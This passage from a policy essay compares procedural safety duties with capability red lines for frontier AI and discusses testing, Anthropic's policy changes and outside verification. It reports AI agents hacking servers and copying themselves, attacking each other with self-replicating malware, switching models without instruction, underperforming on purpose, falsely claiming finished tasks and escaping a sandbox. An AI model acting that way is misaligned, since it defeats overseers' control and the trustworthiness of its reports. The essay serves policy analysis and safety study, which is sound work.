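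Procedures are still political because someone has to run them. In May 2026, Lehane told reporters that a global body could include China (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). A month later, after a lunch with G7 leaders, he spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries" (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. China might accept a duty to test models but refuse to join a system run by such a coalition. Admitting foreign evaluators would also mean showing them commercial and perhaps military secrets.

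American support is uncertain too. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the page that carries Aguirre's (2026) statement, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

### From a test to a safer model

Procedures reduce risk in four steps. The developer tests a model and finds a danger. The developer then discloses it, outsiders check the finding, and someone corrects the problem before the model harms people.

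Testing works only if testers look for the right danger early enough. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident because they can list the ways a reactor fails. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is much harder for general-purpose models, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Timing matters because developers use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's 2026 policy covers internal models that pose significant extra risks, and gives the company 30 days after identifying such a model to publish a discussion of it. But very frequent testing can be a mistake. In 2024, Anthropic changed the interval for reassessing its models from three months of accumulated improvements to six because the shorter cycle forced teams to prioritize frequency.

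Disclosure has to include bad news and reach someone who can act on it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. Anthropic also allows itself to redact trade secrets from its public reports. A regulator would need the unredacted reports, because a public reader may not be able to tell whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion.

Outside reviewers need expertise, access and independence. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, reviewers were to have no financial interest in the company, receive a nearly complete report and publish their comments. But the policy required such a review only if a report was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, and the company itself judged whether both conditions were met. A model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024,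 into one. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's proposals for regulation, finds that most of what they need does not exist yet, including the institutions that would assess models.

Correction requires both a remedy and someone with the power and will to apply it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them. This supports process duties that carry penalties, but existing methods may not be enough as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems,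 according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If no remedy exists, the only correction left is to withhold the model, and a pure process duty does not require that.

Moderate weaknesses at each step add up. Suppose each of the four steps works 80% of the time, provided the previous one worked. The whole chain then succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Adding a second, equally good and independent tester would raise the first step to 96%, but the whole chain only to 49%. Blocking release after every confirmed finding would instead guarantee correction and raise the whole chain to 51%. Incident reports and whistleblowers offer another chance to catch a danger that testing missed, though often after people have started using the model.

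Anthropic provides some of the best evidence that a safety framework can change what a developer does. To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, the company developed better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It put the standard into effect in May 2025. But the standard was part of a conditional prohibition, a promise not to release such models without adequate safeguards, so its success is weak evidence that procedures work on their own.

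### Full compliance and a dangerous model

Anthropic's policy shows how a developer could comply fully and still release a model it knows to be dangerous. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They may consider that rivals' models already pose similar risks. If that plays a major role in their decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body, must also approve. Each year a third party reviews "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A release after an alarming finding would pass this review if everyone whose approval was required had given it and the company had published the required report.

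Supporters of procedures can reply that publishing a finding of unacceptable risk is a restraint, since customers, courts and legislators would see it. Williams and Freund doubt that this restraint is as strong as a promise to pause. They expect a report that admits unacceptable risk but defends release to provoke less reaction than a broken promise.

Another reply is to add a general safety standard. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that the law first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and third parties closely monitor how they do so. More specific rules would follow as good practice emerges. This would close the gap, but the minimum standard would no longer consist only of procedures, because a developer could complete every procedure and still break the law.

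Some prominent supporters of transparency laws now want more than transparency. Anthropic backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. In September, the legislators behind the three state laws asked developers to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) write that coordinated pacing is likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

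### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can also loosen them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to applying stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain capability, and to pausing development and deployment if it could not apply them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

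The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed theft of model weights moved into the second group. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its promise to explain, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, how it had reduced risks to acceptable levels.

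Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy keeps two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot match their safety. The company kept its existing safeguards.

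Anthropic's main justification is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also found that its thresholds were ambiguous, that governments moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the later requirements easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

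In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have stopped trusting safety promises from any lab. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, because they prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

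The change gives each side an argument. Anthropic dropped a conditional prohibition but added procedures, including a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. Supporters of procedures can conclude that procedures survive competition better than a promise to pause. Supporters of red lines can answer that an international rule would bind competitors too, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for backing down. Anthropic's own recommendations partly support this answer, since the company wants third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers and wants countries to harmonise their standards.

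A duty only to publish a safety framework would not have prevented the change, because both the old policy and the new one would satisfy it. States could require a regulator's consent before a developer weakens its framework, or specify minimum safeguards the framework must contain. Either option would give developers less control over the limits.

### Procedures and the race

Campaigners for prohibitions fear that procedures would make a dangerous race look acceptable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a "light-touch" future in which private companies keep developing AI with limited government intervention. They rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as high, and expect companies to keep racing. A mandatory minimum standard with penalties would be stricter than that scenario, but it would delay a developer who complied only for as long as the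 procedures took.

Support from the largest developers adds to the suspicion. In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published proposals for regulation within about five weeks of each other. Axios reports a fear of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the biggest companies because they already have the lawyers and technical staff to comply. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. That would protect most small companies, but a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance as soon as it reached the frontier.

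The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, argued for the prohibition side in September 2026, in reply to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), praised the leaders' proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer to admit on-site inspectors, but called them "first steps". Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants countries to fund hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

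Brakel insists that governments must not give AI companies a liability shield. Procedures could have the same effect if courts treated completed tests and audits as proof of reasonable care. Victims could then lose cases they would otherwise have won, and developers would have less financial reason to do more than the minimum. Negotiators could prevent this by stating that compliance is no defence against a claim for damages.

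Aguirre, FLI's president, had called for much stricter national laws four days earlier. Companies would need licences before developing a system and again before releasing it, and executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm. Countries would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities and bar from their markets any company that failed basic safety requirements.

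Supporters of procedures can answer that these measures, like the Beijing red lines, would depend on testing and inspection, so states that agreed on those first would be building part of what FLI wants. This assumes there is enough time for a second agreement. Aguirre thinks companies have already lost control of their products, which would make it dangerous to spend years gathering evidence before setting any limits. Casper and colleagues, whose argument favours procedures, also warn that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

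## Whether dangerous capabilities can be defined and measured

A developer breaches a capability red line by building a model with a forbidden ability, so a regulator needs a definition of that ability and a test that can detect it. Researchers can now test autonomous replication in some detail, and they can indirectly measure how much a model helps with weapons. Self-improvement is harder to define, because people and AI already share the work of building new models.

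### Autonomous replication

*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades a model's ability to copy itself on six levels. At level 0 the model copies files within its own working folder, at level 3 it transfers itself to a remote machine, and at level 4 it spreads across a network. A ban on all copying would forbid even level 0, which is routine for a coding assistant. People who worry about replication are mostly concerned about the upper levels, especially if the copies are also hard to remove.

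The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked what an AI agent would need in order to spread across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the answer into four abilities:

- Obtaining weights: copying its own weights out of a controlled environment.
- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies.
- Replicating onto compute: installing itself on new machines.
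- Persistence: keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

AISI built 20 evaluations around these abilities. In one, the agent must sign up for a cloud computing account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie. A third tests whether the agent can install a working copy of itself on other machines, and whether that copy can do the same.

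In the first round, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. This threshold is low, since a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would meet it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Every model failed the identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives later scores for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and staying installed.

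AISI concludes that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not conclude that a model that can do them all can replicate, because the model might still fail to string them together undetected. RepliBench is therefore most useful to a developer who has to prove that a model is safe, and it becomes less useful as scores rise.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) have since tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent one prompt and then left it alone. It had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, steal login details, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can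 download and run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In a longer trial, the Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, so these rates would be lower on a well-protected network. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. A rule against an AI system copying "itself" might not cover this, although an unapproved copy of another model could be just as hard to stop.

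Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that large models could spread this way in practice, because moving hundreds of gigabytes would attract attention on a monitored network. This objection is weaker for smaller models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters, or about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, got AI running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep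 improving at the same rate.

The simplified tests left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the model in control ran on other machines.

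Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in their review of the wider evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies on whether each test measured the intended ability, covered its full range and predicted what would happen outside the laboratory. They called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. Their search ended in August 2025, so it missed both of the 2026 experiments, which would probably have raised the rating. Their point about realism still applies, as no study scored highly on predicting real-world behaviour. For the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test that does, because they cannot, for example, release a self-copying AI onto the internet to see how far it spreads.

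### Help with weapons

Researchers measure uplift by recruiting people without specialist training and splitting them into two groups, ideally at random. One group gets an AI model and the other gets only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders compare the results.

AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for people using frontier models than for people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How many more people succeed with AI depends on the success rate without it. If 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would. If only 1% succeeded, about 4.5% of the AI group would. A treaty that banned "substantial" uplift would have to specify whether that meant the odds ratio or the number of additional people who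 succeed.

A person with a feasible protocol is also still far from having a weapon. AISI found that novices could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is only limited evidence that heavier use caused the success, since motivated participants may both work harder and ask more questions. Researchers test people on safer tasks because having them build a weapon would be unethical, so drafters have to decide how much success at those tasks counts as evidence of danger.

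Written tests are cheaper than trials but less informative. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, the best models score up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs. Such tests can therefore no longer rule out danger, as Anthropic found with its own quick tests. High scores don't establish danger either, because doing the work takes more than knowing the answers.

A model's measured effect also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If the group has only the internet, the test shows the model's full effect. If the group may also use last year's models, each new model appears to add little. Five releases that each raised the odds by 36% would together multiply them by about 4.7, but none would breach a limit set at a doubling. Drafters could fix the comparison at the tools available on a certain date, but regulators would eventually block models for giving help that people could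 already get elsewhere.

### Self-improvement under human direction

The Beijing list would forbid systems that can improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. That rule was easier to interpret when people wrote most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

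If approval means that a person sets the goal, Anthropic's practice easily complies with the red line, but so does a system that does a year of research on its own after a single instruction. If approval means that a person examines every change, the rule could prohibit a lot of ordinary automated work, and an engineer who clicked "accept" a thousand times a day would still satisfy it. A more workable rule would name the decisions that people must make, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model access to company systems. Such a rule would govern how a company operates, so testing a model could not show a breach.

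Some cases are already hard to classify. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that an AI agent changed the model it was running on without anyone telling it to. If a person had approved the agent's task but not the switch, lawyers could argue about whether approval of the task covered the switch, and whether switching to a different model counts as an improvement.

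Tests of AI's ability to do AI research do not settle the matter either. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) consists of six jobs involved in building an AI system, from the initial training to running a cluster of computers. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human baseline on all six and scored 1.25 on the overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. *Singularity-Bench* says that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", meaning the ability to improve every stage of its own development. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study from three months earlier, covers seven models and 36 long research tasks, and concludes that current agents work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". Newer models may explain part of the difference, but *Beyond Final Scores* also examines how agents work, not only what they achieve. A model could therefore cross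 a red line based on final results without crossing one based on independent research.

AI researchers disagree about whether to set red lines at all. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured transparency, whatever they thought of red lines. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive.

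Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them, including that a concrete line can fail to match the risk behind it. The milestones that interviewees suggested as signs of rapid progress have this problem. A professor proposed a model that can write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and a researcher at a nonprofit proposed a system that trains a seven-billion-parameter model with very little human help. A regulator could check either milestone, but an AI could reach both without setting off runaway improvement. Someone drafting a rule in 2024 might have drawn the line at AI that writes most of a leading company's code. Anthropic has since passed that point, and people still dispute what that means for the risk.

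An abstract red line describes the danger more directly but is harder to apply. For example, "self-improvement" could include an AI that slightly speeds up a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. Another interviewee, at a frontier company, thought any near-term threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once AI reached it.

These interviews are good evidence of the problems that informed people see, but they don't reliably show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts.

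### "Is able to" and "does"

Rules about what a system can do need different tests from rules about what it does. To measure ability, testers remove obstacles such as refusals and instruct the model to try its hardest. To learn about behaviour, they put the model in a realistic situation and watch what it does without being told to.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate and left refusals out of the success rates, which is the right choice for measuring ability. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest, or 15% of all runs. The corresponding figures for a larger Qwen model were 19% and 7%. These rates don't measure how often a model would try to replicate without instructions. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts when it published its trends report, but Air and colleagues cite an experiment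 in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure with access to a cluster of machines.

AI systems can also behave dangerously in ways that a ban on a specific ability does not cover. In an Anthropic experiment described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Claude agents with competing objectives attacked each other with self-replicating malware. The agents did not copy themselves, so a ban on AI self-replication would not cover this behaviour.

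Safeguards can stop a system that has a dangerous ability from using it, but only until someone breaks them. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different harmful requests, in every system it has tested. But the effort needed varies. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Both would fail the campaigners' proposed requirement that a system refuse every request for help with a biological weapon. A rule that set a minimum number of hours an expert must need to break a system would distinguish between them, but it would mean accepting that a determined attacker might succeed.

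Releasing a model's weights removes most of this protection. Users can remove refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people hold. For these models, a rule about behaviour is little use unless it also limits ability. AISI estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears behind strong safeguards could be available without them in less than a year. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. Developers may be able to prevent some abilities by removing harmful material from the training data. AISI considers the early evidence promising but does not yet know how well the method works in practice.

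### Errors in testing

A test can miss an ability if the testers do not try hard enough to draw it out. After AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Some models can also hide their abilities by performing badly on purpose when instructed to, and AISI's methods of detecting this were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started. Models often recognise tests and may act differently in them.

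Tests can also miss an ability by chance. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs in which it did not refuse. A model that succeeded once in every hundred attempts would have a 62% chance of failing all 47. It might look harmless in the laboratory and still replicate if someone ran it thousands of times.

Small samples also make a numerical limit hard to enforce. GPT-5.4's 12 successes in 36 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 20% and 50%. If the legal limit were 40%, the regulator and the company could both cite this result to support their positions.

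False alarms are common when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 100 models are tested and five are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag four or five dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones. About two thirds of the alarms would be false, and there would still be a 41% chance that at least one dangerous model passed.

When a test raises a false alarm, a ban keeps a useful model off the market, while a process duty leads to an alarming report and probably to more tests. Process duties therefore have an advantage where tests are poor and the possible harm is reversible. Where the harm is irreversible, supporters of red lines can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous model.

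### Lines that models may have crossed already

Cyberattack is the clearest case. The Beijing line applies to systems that can autonomously cause major financial damage or comparable harm. In late 2023, the models AISI tested could rarely complete apprentice-level tasks. In 2025, it tested the first model that could complete at least one task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. In spring 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Air and colleagues add that Anthropic's Mythos model independently found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox.

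Some current models have probably crossed the Beijing line. Success in a simulation does not prove that a model could rob a well-defended bank, but the line does not require a well-defended target, and plenty of organisations with money to lose have poor security. IDAIS would place the burden of proof on developers, which strengthens this conclusion. By contrast, a developer can have a highly capable model and still comply with the campaign's ban on uncontrolled release, as long as it keeps the model under control.

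For the other lines, the answer depends on how strictly drafters define them.

| Line | Loose reading, which current AI meets | Strict reading, which these tests have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | After one prompt, an agent installs a working copy of a model on a vulnerable server | An AI system keeps spreading across defended networks and resists removal |
| Weapons | Non-specialists write better laboratory protocols with AI than without it | Non-specialists come substantially closer to a working weapon |
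| Self-improvement | AI writes most of the code at a company that builds AI | AI designs and trains better successors while people make none of the decisions |
| Cyberattack | A model completes a simulated attack with many steps | A model causes major losses at a well-defended organisation without help |

If states adopted a ban that existing models already breach, they could order companies to withdraw those models. This would work for models on company servers but not for weights that people have already downloaded. It would also take the models away from defenders, who can use the same skills to find and fix vulnerabilities. States could instead exempt existing models, as Scher and colleagues do for models trained before their treaty. That would leave the known danger in place, and the ban might still block a newer model with the same ability and better safeguards.

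Another option is to raise the line above what current models can do. This preserves the prohibition, but developers may expect the next line to move as well. Companies' own thresholds have also shifted. Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped using replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards by the time Air and colleagues demonstrated it from start to finish. States could also allow the capability but forbid releasing models that have it without protection, which would turn the red line into a conditional prohibition.

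Opponents of red lines can argue that if AI crosses a line and no disaster follows, the line was in the wrong place. This is a fair criticism of a line drawn at file copying. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where safeguards and restricted access may have prevented worse harm. A capability can also be dangerous before anyone uses it to cause serious harm.

### What counts as adequate testing

Process duties are also hard to define. A treaty that requires "adequate" testing does not specify whether that means an afternoon or several months. Nor have specialists agreed on what would count as "state of the art" under the EU's code. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for modelling risk. One traces scenarios from a hazard to the resulting harm and estimates the risk of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on earlier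 ones. Experts have trouble estimating these probabilities reliably, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same AI model.

A stricter duty could specify the details of testing, such as the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the removal of refusals. Even then, two companies could use the same token budget (tokens are the units of text a model processes) and one could test its model far more thoroughly than the other. AISI's best set-up for cyber tasks reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that its ordinary set-up needed.

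Detailed test requirements, like concrete red lines, can also become outdated quickly. Every model failed the fake identity card task in the first round of RepliBench, but AISI expected scores to improve substantially because image generation had already advanced. A treaty that relied on that task as evidence of safety would soon have needed a different test.

The criteria that Uuk and colleagues used could serve as a general standard for good tests. Requiring high scores for predicting real-world behaviour would be too strict, since none of their 19 studies achieved that. Tests could meet a lower standard, but regulators would have to interpret the results more cautiously.

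A badly drafted process duty causes fewer problems than a badly drafted ban. A duty to test for cyber abilities still applies after models become good at cyberattacks, and the results can help decide what to test next. The main danger of a loosely worded duty is false reassurance. A developer could comply by giving a model five attempts at replication, with poor tools and refusals left in place, then reporting that it had found no ability to replicate.

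## Whether compliance can be checked, and what earlier treaties show

A reliable test does little for an international minimum standard if only the developer can run it. Governments would have to check the companies in their own territory and would also want to check each other.

### What an inspector would need

To enforce a capability red line, an inspector needs a complete list of a developer's models, including those used only internally. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one, called "Model 2" in the company's August 2026 *Risk Report*. An inspector who tested only the models on sale would have missed it. The inspector also needs versions of each model that do not refuse requests, enough computing power for long tests, and tests that rival governments trust.

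Evaluators with access to a model may still be unable to tell whether it crosses a red line. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities with those tests. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. This evidence might not be enough to permit a release if developers had to prove that their models were below a line, as IDAIS proposed, but it would also not be enough to stop one if the regulator had to prove that a model was above the line.

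Showing that no forbidden model exists is even harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Finding one forbidden model proves a breach, but to confirm compliance an inspector has to rule out every place where a developer could have trained or stored one.

Process duties are easier to check at a basic level. An inspector can find out in minutes whether a developer filed its report on time. To find out whether the results are genuine, the inspector needs the underlying records and the means to repeat some tests. If a developer falsified 20 of 200 reported test results, an inspector who repeated ten tests at random would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one falsified result (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). But repeating a badly designed test reproduces its mistakes, so to judge whether the tests were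 any good, the inspector needs expertise and much of the same access that checking a capability red line would require.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn by checking a procedure. Anthropic's August 2026 report argues at length that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic based this argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

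Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker.

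This outside review was useful because it gave the public information that Anthropic's own report did not. It was limited, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. An auditor of procedures would have found everything in order but would not have learned whether the next model was safe. A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models improve.

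Reviewers can also catch plain errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The review found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

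When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. If a company uses a model only internally, the public may never see this evidence.

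METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a treaty had tied a ban to that threshold, regulators would have had to determine whether the models had crossed it, but a well-informed reviewer could say only that it was plausible.

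The doubt came from ambiguous evidence as well as secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### Access and independence

Anthropic changed the terms for outside evaluators in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its right to veto the team's reports. It can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture,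 and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A treaty could fix the last problem by requiring states to give evaluators a legal right of access, as bank supervisors have. It could also require evaluators to avoid conflicts of interest, though this would shrink an already small pool of experts.

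Voluntary access also leaves gaps between countries. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American companies, took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). China would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit as its inspector, and the United States would be at least as wary of a Chinese one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, doubts that verification should come first. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather companies and outside investigators produced much more concrete evidence and published as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy what works, and scientists could judge the evaluators' work. For a treaty, this favours a duty to produce specified evidence over a duty to make an "adequate"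 assessment.

However, publishing the evidence behind an assessment can help a developer's competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its assessment of research acceleration, to avoid helping other AI developers. If rivals could learn from every inspection report how to train better models, a rule meant to slow a race could speed it up.

### Monitoring computing power

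Rival states would probably start by checking what they can observe without each other's permission. Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence agencies can reveal roughly what another state is investing in chips and power supply, but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. Larger installations are also easier to detect. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities draw about 22 kilowatts, similar to three electric cars charging at home.

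Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power data, whistleblowers and inspections at a state's request. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this checking and allow a wider range of uses.

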